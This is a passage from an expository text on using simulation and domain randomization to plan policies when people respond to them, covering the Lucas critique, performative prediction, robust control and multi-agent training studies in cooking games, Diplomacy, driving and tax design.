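Lucas assumed that capital costs firms 14% a year and that equipment loses 15% of its value to wear. The cost of using a machine priced at 100 for a year is the price paid plus 14%, minus its value at the end of the year. The figures below apply his formula to a 10% credit. The occasional credit lasts one year and is then unavailable for five years on average.

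| Situation | Price plus capital cost | Expected value a year later | Cost of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, ever | 114.00 | 85.00 | 29.00 |
| Permanent credit | 102.60 | 76.50 | 26.10 |
| Occasional credit, in a year with it | 102.60 | 85.00 | 17.60 |
| Occasional credit, in a year without it | 114.00 | 83.30 | 30.70 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only 2.90, because it also makes new machines cheaper next year, which lowers the value of the used one. The occasional credit makes a year with it 13.10 cheaper than a year without it. That is about 4.5 times as much, and in Lucas's model investment rises in proportion. If the credit is available every other year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas adds that firms that adjust more slowly would probably respond somewhat less strongly. Still, a planner who took the estimate for a permanent credit and allowed for an error of 50% either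 way would greatly underestimate the response to an occasional one.

Lucas makes the same point about the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake a general increase for stronger demand for their own goods. As long as average inflation stays the same, the data show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government permanently raises inflation to increase output, sellers come to expect the higher rate, and output returns to normal.

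Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that this was evidence about what a new policy would do. Likewise, a planner who checks a simulator against last year's records does not gain evidence about what a new plan would do.

His calculations show that behaviour could change a great deal, but they don't show that it did. Keynesian economists later questioned whether such changes explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. Researchers have to determine case by case whether a parameter depends on the plan, and how strongly.

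### Correcting the plan after each attempt

The organization sending letters could measure the acceptance rate after each campaign and adjust the next one. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when people adjust predictive models in this way. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

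Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the model, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss, or error, on a data point $z$. The model's real average loss, its performative risk, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the error on each data point and the data themselves. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the data that the current model $\theta_t$ produced and finds the best model for them:

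$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. With a stronger response, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to obtain credit. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded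 strongly.

The letters campaign can go wrong in both ways. Suppose the organization has 10,000 addresses and always sends the number of letters that would be best at the last rate it measured. It writes to everyone, finds a rate of 0.4%, and concludes that letters lose money. Next time it sends only a few as a test, finds a rate near 4%, and writes to everyone again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can jump between extremes like this when the loss is linear, as it is here in the number of letters for any fixed rate.

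A more cautious organization adds 100 letters after each profitable campaign and removes 100 after each loss. It settles near 3,000 letters, where the rate is 1% and the net gain is zero. It passes the best number, 1,000, on the way up and keeps going because the letters are still profitable on average.

At 3,000 letters, the organization's estimate of the acceptance rate is exactly right. Researchers have long debated whether such accuracy is possible. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts must fail because people react to them. Thirty years later, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are always possible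 and can be found efficiently, but are often undesirable.

A stable point is not always so poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under additional conditions on the loss, stable points lie close to the best choice, and closer still when the response is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for stable points converge to the worst available choice. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) have since presented more ways of reaching stability. These would only make the letters campaign more reliable at reaching 3,000.

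### Randomizing the response

A better simulator would include a response rule, a description of how people or institutions change their behaviour when the plan acts on them. Let $\rho_\varphi(\pi)$ be the parameter values that result when people respond to plan $\pi$, and let $\varphi$ be the unknown numbers in that rule. The planner then draws $\varphi$ at random instead of the parameters themselves:

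$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[J(\pi,\rho_\varphi(\pi))\big].$$

In the letters example, suppose the planner knows that the rate has the form $0.04/(1+n/k)$ but doesn't know that $k$ is 1,000, and considers 500 and 2,000 equally likely. The plan with the best average gain is then to send about 1,136 letters. Its real gain is about 991 out of a possible 1,000, even though neither simulated value of $k$ is correct. The plan based on fixed rates was useless, although the planner's range included the real rate at the best campaign size.

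So domain randomization can handle people who respond to the plan, provided the planner randomizes the response. In this example, though, the planner had the advantage of knowing the form of the rule. The next table keeps the plan of 1,136 letters but changes how people actually respond.

| Real response | Best number of letters | Best gain | Gain with 1,136 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed form, with $k=1000$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 991 |
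| The rate falls in a straight line from 4% to zero at 2,000 letters | 750 | 1,125 | 827 |
| The rate stays at 4%, but a regulator cancels every acceptance if the campaign exceeds 1,000 letters | 1,000 | 3,000 | −1,136 |

If the curve is somewhat different, the planner loses about a quarter of the possible gain. The regulator turns the campaign into a complete loss, which the planner could not have foreseen by testing any value of $k$.

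Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, prove a general version of this. In their procedure, the planner tries a variety of plans, fits a response rule to the results, and picks the plan that is best under the fitted rule. Its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

$$2\,(\text{error from the wrong form}+\text{error from limited data}).$$

When a response rule is estimated from $n$ observations, the error from limited data shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the error from giving the rule the wrong form remains however much data is collected. An imperfect response rule can still be worth using, because learning without one can be extremely slow. For one method that doesn't use a response rule, the error shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the plan. If $d$ is five, then, ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1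 takes about a million observations. A response rule of the right form would need about a hundred, though few governments could try a reform even that many times.

The trials also have to be large enough to provoke the response. If the organization tests 100 letters, it can expect 3.3 acceptances when $k$ is 500 and 3.8 when $k$ is 2,000, a difference too small to detect. With 1,000 letters, it can expect 13 and 27 respectively. A small pilot may therefore reveal little about how people will respond to the full plan.

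Some response rules are easier to measure. In an experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. Lenders there use similar data to score borrowers, who learn which habits raise their credit limits. The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls, to measure how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and text messages were easier than calls.

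The team then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners. When participants learned how the classification worked, standard methods lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while a method that accounted for manipulation lost about 8%. Björkegren and colleagues had assumed that the cost of changing a habit grows with the square of the change. That assumption is unlikely to be exactly right, but the method still performed much better than one that assumed no response. The team measured the response in advance by paying people to change one habit at a time. A ministry could perhaps do the same with inspections.

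### Learning and deliberate opposition

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. The response rules for the letters are based on the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary reactions, such as those of firms to a tax credit they understand, but it fails when people learn from repeated contact with the plan.

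Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the government to randomize which markets inspectors visited, how often, and whether on a predictable schedule. Surveyors posing as customers recorded whether vendors were still selling hake. The inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Vendors learned the predictable schedules and moved their sales to other days and markets. Many hid the fish but kept selling it. More frequent visits were less effective, apparently because they gave vendors more chances to discover what the inspectors overlooked.

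In the model behind the study, a vendor compares the profit from selling with the expected fine. Suppose selling earns 10, the fine is 40, hiding the fish costs 2, and the vendor expects an inspection half the time. The expected result of selling openly is $10-20=-10$. If hiding the fish avoids the fine in only a fifth of inspections, the result is $10-16-2=-8$, and the vendor obeys the ban. Once the vendor has learned to avoid the fine in four fifths of inspections, the result is $10-4-2=4$, and the ban no longer deters the sale, even though the fine and the inspections have not changed.

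A simulator can include this by tracking what vendors have learned and randomizing how fast they learn. The simulated episodes must be long enough for the learning to matter, or the simulation will favour frequent inspections that work for only a few weeks. Planners can also look for measures that give vendors less to learn. In the 2019 version of *Slippery Fish*, a campaign that informed consumers about the ban achieved two thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. The government chose to expand that campaign.

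Deliberate opposition is harder to simulate. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to monitor and punish nurses who neglected their work. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect. Suppose one legal challenge in a hundred would overturn the filter rule. If the simulator draws challenges at random, the rule fails in 1% of simulated worlds and looks safe. An industry association with good lawyers will search for that one challenge. The average over random responses is then a poor estimate of the result, even if the list of possible responses is accurate. Random disturbances worked better than trained opponents for the robot hand, but nobody was trying to make the real hand drop its cube.

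*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) addresses a real opponent, the poachers in a Ugandan national park. Park records indicate that ranger patrols deter poaching, but not exactly how poachers respond. The study therefore looks for patrol plans with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's result in a given scenario and the best result possible in that scenario. This protects against unfavorable values of the response parameters, but still assumes that poachers behave according to the model.

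Researchers have also trained policies with simulated partners that react or learn. An opponent that reacts or learns can find weaknesses the planner overlooked, but only with moves the simulator includes.

### Replies from economics

Lucas proposed that planners still use simulation, but treat government measures as rules, such as "offer the credit whenever demand falls below a set level", and estimate how behaviour depends on the rule. Economists have developed this into models built on parameters that are meant to stay the same when public policy changes, such as people's willingness to postpone consumption or the productivity of machines. These models derive behaviour by assuming that people try to do as well as they can under whatever rule is in force. An early example, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, used existing models of the American economy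 to simulate different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations adjust.

This approach gives planners the form of the response rule, which they need most, but it assumes that tastes and technology stay the same, that people pursue the goals in the model, and that they understand the new rule. Lucas thought the response could be predicted only when the government announces and explains the change. He saw no hope of forecasting the effects of improvised measures, and a reform without precedent may be closer to those than to a familiar rule.

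This approach also has a consistency problem. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a demonstration by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the Lucas critique applies to it too. People who think ahead also have views about which rule the government is likely to adopt next, and a simulation that changes the rule from outside leaves those views out. Grossman's remedy is to model the government's choices as well, which means the planner's behaviour must also be explained.

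Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from the suspicion that the model is wrong. In their version of robust control, a decision-maker has one approximate model and chooses the plan that does best if the worst model within a set distance of it is true. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, apply similar reasoning to response rules. They begin with a best guess $D$ of how the data respond and minimize the worst loss over all responses $\tilde D$ close to it:

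$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde D}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\tilde D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde D(\theta)\,\|\,D(\theta)\big)\le\delta\ \text{ for every }\theta.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and $\delta$ limits how far the real response may differ from the best guess. If the real response is within that limit, the real loss cannot exceed the calculated worst case. This is the coverage premise applied to responses instead of parameters. The KL measure also rules out any outcome that the best guess gives zero probability. If the planner's guess includes no regulator who cancels acceptances, the worst case won't include one either, however large $\delta$ is.

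In a simple example, Xue and Sun show that this kind of robustness acts as a penalty on the size of the intervention. The letters campaign gives a similar result when the planner considers 500 and 2,000 for $k$:

| What the planner optimizes | Letters | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | About 1,136 | 991 |
| Smallest maximum regret | About 1,130 | 992 |
| Gain in the worst case | 500 | 833 |

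Preparing for the worst case gives up about a sixth of the possible gain. But if the regulator with the 1,000-letter limit existed, the campaign of 500 letters would earn 1,500, while the other two would lose everything they spent. The smaller campaign would have protected the planner from a regulator nobody had modelled, but only because the limit happened to be above 500.

In mechanism design, economists choose the rules so that the desired response is in people's own interest, rather than predicting how people will respond to given rules. Robust mechanism design, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed from 2005 onwards, tries to do this without assuming that the designer knows what the participants believe about one another.

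Suppose the government wants to hire one company to install all the filters. Each company submits a sealed price, the lowest wins, and the government pays the winner the second-lowest price. Take a company whose true cost is 60. If the lowest rival price is 80, it earns 20 by asking for 60, and asking for more wouldn't raise its payment but could lose it the contract. If the lowest rival price is 50, it could win only by taking the job at a loss. Asking for its true cost is therefore best whatever it expects the others to do, so the planner doesn't need a range for those expectations.

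The result still depends on the companies knowing their costs, caring about their own profits and acting separately. If there are only two and they agree in advance, one can ask for 60 and the other for 200, and the government pays 200. The companies must also believe that the government will keep to its rule after it sees the prices. The auction settles only who installs the filters and for how much, so the government would need another mechanism or a response rule for whether the factories then run them.

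## Training with varied simulated partners in games, traffic and economic experiments

The filter rule involves factories, courts and inspectors, so if it worked in simulation and then failed in practice, it would be hard to tell which part of the simulator was wrong. Computer games are simpler because their rules are already a program, which researchers can run unchanged during training. Only the players can differ from reality, so if a control policy does well with simulated players and badly with real ones, the difference must come from the players. This makes games a good test of the fidelity premise, which is that a simulator with the right parameters produces what would really happen.

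Researchers randomize simulated partners' skill, their goals, or how closely the partners keep to recorded human play.

### Why partners are harder than opponents

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, a program trained this way can do without a range of simulated opponents. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play in such games converges to a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does.

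Cooperation has no such guarantee. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. A control policy that trains only with copies of itself settles on one side and never trains with a partner that steps to the other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested how well policies trained without human data play with a simulated human partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, fill a pot with ingredients, and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward. The policies did very well when paired with copies of themselves but drastically worse with the simulated human, a network that imitated recorded human play.

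An obvious remedy is to draw a different partner for each episode. If $S(\pi',\pi)$ is the expected joint score when policy $\pi$ plays with partner $\pi'$, and $P$ is the pool of partners, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim P}\big[S(\pi',\pi)\big].$$

This is the formula for domain randomization with a partner in place of the friction coefficient.

### Partners with different skills and goals

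Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built such a pool for the cooking game and named domain randomization as one of the methods they drew on. They trained 32 networks by self-play, each from different random starting weights, so that the networks would develop different habits. They saved each network before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them beginners, average players and experts without extra training. They then trained a new policy with partners from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new policy had to adapt to them.

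To find out which kind of variety mattered, they trained another version with only the fully trained partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode with simulated partners from outside the pool.

| Test partner | Trained with experts only | Trained with all three skill levels |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating human players | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Other self-play networks | 6.9 | 11.2 |
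| Untrained networks | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Varying the size and memory of the partner networks as well brought no further improvement.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes with a random sequence of partners and kitchens. Teams with the new policy delivered more soup on average than teams with any rival, including a policy trained with an imitation of human players. People also preferred the new policy as a partner. Leaving the weaker partners out of training worsened the results with real people too.

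People stood still much more than skilled networks do. A policy trained only with experts rarely encounters this behavior during training, but the pool with all skill levels included partners that behaved this way. Although untrained networks are poor models of people, including them exposed the policy to this human habit without anyone having to describe it in advance.

The training used no human data, but Strouse and colleagues guided their choice among versions by testing them with simulated partners, including the network that imitated people. The rival based on human data was also trained on very little of it, because the team had recorded only five games per kitchen and set half of the data aside for the imitation network used in testing.

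The pool can still leave out partners who care about something other than the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice and tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained to maximize the score makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and a policy trained by Strouse and colleagues' method then ruins the tomato soup. The remedy is to include partners who prefer tomatoes, even though this lowers their score.

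This is a coverage failure, and adding more partners of the same kind would not fix it. Even a pool of 32,000 efficient cooks would contain hardly any who make tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues had anticipated the problem in general terms, warning that their method needs a known and fixed reward and may produce poor partners if people approach the task with a different goal. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces the fixed pool with a generative model that can produce new partners, and adjusts the model with a small amount of human data where available.

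### Varying the kitchen instead of the cook

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, randomized the environment instead of the partner. Their policy trained only with a copy of itself, but each time in a new kitchen from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable layouts.

A smaller game shows why this could help. Two players start on opposite sides of an empty grid and earn points by moving to different green squares. If the squares never move, a fixed rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down" works perfectly for two copies of one network but fails with a partner that has learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, no fixed rule works, so the players have to learn to respond to the situation. Jha and colleagues' policy scored 0.931 with an unfamiliar partner on a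 grid it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955.

Jha and colleagues tested their policy with 80 people, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens where it had never practised. It scored higher than a policy trained in the same kitchen by Strouse and colleagues' method, but lower than E3T, which had also practised in the test kitchen. E3T makes the training partner act partly at random and learns to predict what the partner will do next. Yet people rated Jha and colleagues' policy the more adaptable and enjoyable partner, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it lost points partly by going along with people whose strategy was poor.

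Two of the methods trained policies with varied or unpredictable partners, but in only one kitchen. Both scored zero in 100 kitchens that none of the policies had seen, even with simulated partners.

The experiment used no human data for training, which is encouraging for planners. A ministry may know the plausible range of budgets and fuel prices better than it knows how officials behave, and varying those budgets and prices in training might partly make up for its weaker knowledge of officials. But getting out of a partner's way helps in nearly every kitchen because the two cooks always want the same thing, and it would be a bad habit for a regulator facing an industry association.

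### Drivers with random priorities

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. One network controls them all, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each receives rewards for reaching its own destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and sudden acceleration.

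The program draws the weights on these rewards separately for each road user. Some drivers become cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling but not those of anyone else, so it has to handle neighbours with unknown priorities. After training, engineers can choose the weights for their own car.

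Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips, and used no recordings of human drivers. It cost less than $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

The policy then beat the best specialized systems on three public benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision. On the Waymax benchmark, they judged only five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Other simulated cars caused more than half of the 187, sometimes by swerving straight into the policy's car.

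The test was limited because no live person drove in it, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the scenarios as recorded driving among humans. In two of the three benchmarks, including Waymax, the other vehicles followed variants of a standard formula that sets a car's speed from its surroundings. The Waymax cars also kept to the paths of recorded drivers. The third benchmark used rule-driven cars and scripted events, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The result shows that a policy trained among randomized drivers can cope with several kinds of simulated driver it hasn't met. This is good evidence for randomization, but only indirect evidence that the policy would cope with human drivers.

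Later work helps separate the effect of random reward weights from that of scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, using the same reward function for every agent. More training did not close the gap between how they drove among copies of themselves and how they drove in traffic controlled by formulas. The paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with solving this problem.

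Random priorities are not always enough, though. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Gigaflow's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they were eventually meant to drive. The policies ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. This may be because every driver in such a simulation runs the same network, so even the reckless ones are skilled at avoiding crashes. In the cooking game, by contrast, training included unskilled partners, and they made the largest difference.

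*SPACeR* (2025) adds that a policy that only maximizes its reward may drive in ways people find unpredictable. It therefore rewards behaviour to which a model trained on human driving assigns high probability. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also uses a small amount of human data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) leaves out human drivers but extends self-play to real-world observations, again tested on benchmarks.

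### Staying close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and hardly anyone can win without help from a rival. Bakhtin and colleagues used a version in which players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. Many systems of signals would work, but people use only some of them, and a network trained by playing copies of itself won't necessarily learn the ones people use.

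Bakhtin and colleagues therefore began with a network trained to imitate recorded human games. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that this network gives to move $a$, and $Q(a)$ the move's estimated value. They model a player who wants to win but is drawn towards human habits. Once the calculation has run for long enough, the player's probability of choosing $a$ is approximately

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

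The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the simulated player is pulled towards human play. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the simulated player chooses the rarer move about 40% of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it almost always chooses the rarer move.

Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ for a given opponent, so the program draws it at random from a short list of values. Each value represents a different type of player, from one who mostly follows habit to one who calculates nearly everything. The agent, Diplodocus, plans for this mixture of players, but its own play is only weakly pulled toward habit, so it uses good moves that people tend to overlook.

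Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. An average player scores one seventh, or about 14%. The rankings cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

| Agent | What it practised with | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
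| Diplodocus-High | Players with a medium or strong pull towards human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Players with a very weak or strong pull | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Players who simply imitate people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Itself, with no human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The results show that Diplodocus plays at an expert level for this group, but Bakhtin and colleagues say this doesn't prove that it is better than the best humans, one of whom averaged 25%.

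Human data mattered here. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, but it was mediocre when playing with six people. An expert who reviewed its games without knowing which agent had played them thought it misjudged what people were likely to do. The expert cited a game in which DORA kept expecting a hostile neighbour not to attack.

The benefit of drawing $\lambda$ at random is less certain. The fairest comparison is with BRBot, which practised with a single model of human play. In the tournament, the two differed by four points, less than the standard error of nearly six. The gap was much clearer among simulated players, at 28 to 29% for Diplodocus and 18% for BRBot. But five of the eight simulated players chose their moves by the same method as Diplodocus, so the test may have favoured it.

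### Redistribution rules and taxes

In these games and driving tests, the randomized people are the policy's partners or rivals. A government, by contrast, sets rules for others to follow. Two projects have trained AI systems to design such rules, then tested the rules on groups of people playing for real money.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), from DeepMind, used a game in which players pay into a common fund and a rule determines each player's share of the proceeds. Players start with unequal wealth, and some contribute little while benefiting from what others pay in. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a rule that a majority would vote for. The resulting rule reduced the initial inequality and penalized free riders, and real players preferred it in votes to several standard rules and to rules designed by human players. The study shows that a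 rule developed with reinforcement learning can win votes among real players. It does not show that randomized simulated people could have replaced the human input, because the training optimized for human preferences and people were involved in the design from the start.

The AI Economist uses a simulated economy to design income taxes. Simulated workers gather materials, trade and build, and they learn what benefits them most under the current tax. Meanwhile, a second learning program adjusts the tax rates, so the simulation includes how workers respond to the tax. The main comparison is the Saez tax, a schedule from economic theory whose rates depend on how strongly incomes respond to taxation.

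In *The AI Economist* (2021), the learned tax improved the product of equality and productivity by over 12% compared with the Saez tax in one simulated economy with four workers. With ten workers, the improvement was 8.6%. It is unclear whether the improvement would keep shrinking in an economy of millions.

An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), includes a test with paid participants in groups of four. The researchers took a tax schedule developed in simulations of self-interested learners that used no human data, and applied it to people without retraining or adjusting it. The schedule had done about as well as the Saez tax in simulation. With people, its balance of equality and productivity was again competitive with that of the Saez tax, and it did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

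The participants produced less than the simulated workers had, because they reacted more slowly and often made poor choices, so the simulator would have overestimated total output. But a government choosing between taxes mainly needs to know which one is better, and the simulation was a reasonable guide to that. This qualifies the fidelity premise, because a simulator can get the level of every result wrong and still support the right decision, as long as its errors affect the competing plans about equally.

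### Realistic people and useful people

If simulated people can be useful without being accurate, a planner needs a way to recognize the useful ones. The natural approach is to compare their behaviour with recordings of real people and train with the closest match. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in two tasks.

In the first task, a car drives on a simulated motorway among other drivers. Jiang and colleagues built eight models of those drivers. Three were traditional formulas fitted to recordings from German motorways, three were neural networks trained on the same recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. In the second task, a robot takes an object from a person's hand. The researchers built six models of the person from recordings of people handing things to each other. They trained a policy with each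 model, then tested every policy with every type of model, using versions fitted to recordings not used in training.

They also scored each model on several measures of realism and, for each measure, checked how good a policy they would have obtained by training with the best-scoring model. In the table, 0 means that this model was the best training partner and 1 means that it was the worst.

| Realism score | Motorway | Handover |
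|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of real and simulated movements | 0 to 0.85, depending on how the researchers summarized the movements | 1.00 |
| Average difference across measured features, such as speed and acceleration | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Some other scores did better in certain cases, but none was reliable across both tasks and every way of summarizing the movements. A planner who chose simulated people by the average difference would have picked the best training partner for the motorway task but the worst for the handover.

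These scores are also rather poor measures of realism. Two of the neural-network drivers scored well on several of them but crashed in 49% and 63% of their simulated drives, far more often than real drivers do. The mismatch could therefore mean that realism matters less than people assume, or that the scores miss the kind of realism that matters.

The cross-tests are more direct, because the researchers know exactly which driving model the other cars follow. When those cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, one of the traditional formulas, a policy trained with the same formula earned an average reward of 26.9. Policies trained with five of the other seven models earned more, including those trained with the crash-prone networks.

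In theory, no policy can beat the best one for a given set of drivers, but this result is possible because a real training run stops long before it finds that policy, and well-behaved traffic offers few chances to learn. Most of the driving on Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulated roads also soon became routine, so they discarded up to 80% of the training samples to make the network learn from the rest. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult drivers help in much the same way. If so, the advantage might disappear with longer training, which they did not test.

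The drivers who moved at random crashed in more than 90% of their drives, and training with them produced poor policies. Jiang and colleagues conclude that challenging behaviour needs some structure to be useful. OpenAI's random disturbances of the robot hand had this structure because they followed one fixed rule within each episode.

These findings partly support randomization. Planners don't need a perfect copy of the people they will face, and simulated people who are more troublesome than real ones can be better for training, so wide ranges are more reasonable when the true behaviour is unknown. But planners can't choose those ranges just by matching past records, because a simulated population that matches them well may still be the wrong one to train with, and the only dependable check is to test the finished policy.

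Jiang and colleagues tested their policies only with simulated people and judged each one by its average reward across all eight driver models, five of which crash far more often than real drivers. A policy that had learned to avoid terrible drivers would do well on that average but might be needlessly timid among ordinary drivers.

### What the successes have in common

All the successful experiments had fixed rules. Players couldn't change the kitchen layout in the cooking game or add a supply centre in Diplomacy, so the researchers could put all their effort into varying the people. In the filter example, however, changing the rules is one of the main things people do.

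The available actions were also known in advance, and there were usually few of them. A cook in Strouse and colleagues' kitchens chooses among six at each step. Diplomacy allows far more, with about 26 possible orders per unit on average, so a player with five units has roughly 12 million combinations. But the rules define every order, so no player can invent a new kind the way a company might invent filter rental.

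Each experiment also had a clear score, based on soups, supply centres, collisions or votes. When people had hidden preferences that differed from the official score, as with the tomato soup, an agent trained on that score worked poorly with them. The goals of a public policy are often less clear than those of a cooking game, and the people involved may have reasons to hide what they want.

Finally, researchers could repeat both training and testing. They trained policies over millions or billions of steps and then tested them many times. In Strouse and colleagues' study, 114 people played 20 episodes each. Repetition let the Tartu team discover that its cars disregarded stop signs. The team then had a chance, which a one-off reform does not offer, to correct the fault before any car reached a real street.

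The experiments also left out talk, which is most of what people do in institutions. Bakhtin and colleagues used a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, and the cooks and drivers influenced each other only by moving. Ministries, courts and lobbyists work mainly through language, so rehearsing a plan that involves them would require simulated people who can hold a conversation.

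## Language models as simulated people and organizations

A large language model can hold up one side of a conversation, which the simulated cooks and drivers could not. To make one play a factory manager, a researcher writes a description of the manager and the situation, adds an inspector's opening message, and asks for the manager's reply. The inspector answers, the researcher adds both messages to the text, and the model writes the next reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call a program of this kind a text world model. It takes the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and returns a written account of what happens next:

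$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=\mathcal{M}(s_t,a_t).$$

A language model used as a simulator may write a person's reply, a web page or an error message. It produces plausible text without the known equations that a physics engine works from, and there is rarely a single correct output to compare that text with.

A program can change every part of the description from one episode to the next. For the filter rule, it might vary the following:

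| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Persona | The owner of a small family firm, or the lawyer of a large one |
| Mood | Patient, or still angry about last year's fine |
| Goal | Comply cheaply, or delay until after the election |
| Wording | A formal letter, or a four-word text message |
| Tool failures | The permit database is down, or a form arrives blank |

*PersonaFactory* (2026) contains 743,010 descriptions of people from 177 countries. But randomized rehearsal needs simulated people who behave in varied ways, and Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that varied personas don't guarantee varied behaviour.

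Let $z$ be everything the program randomizes in the description, and let $b$ be some behaviour, such as the number of days before a manager installs the filter. The total variation in $b$ has two parts:

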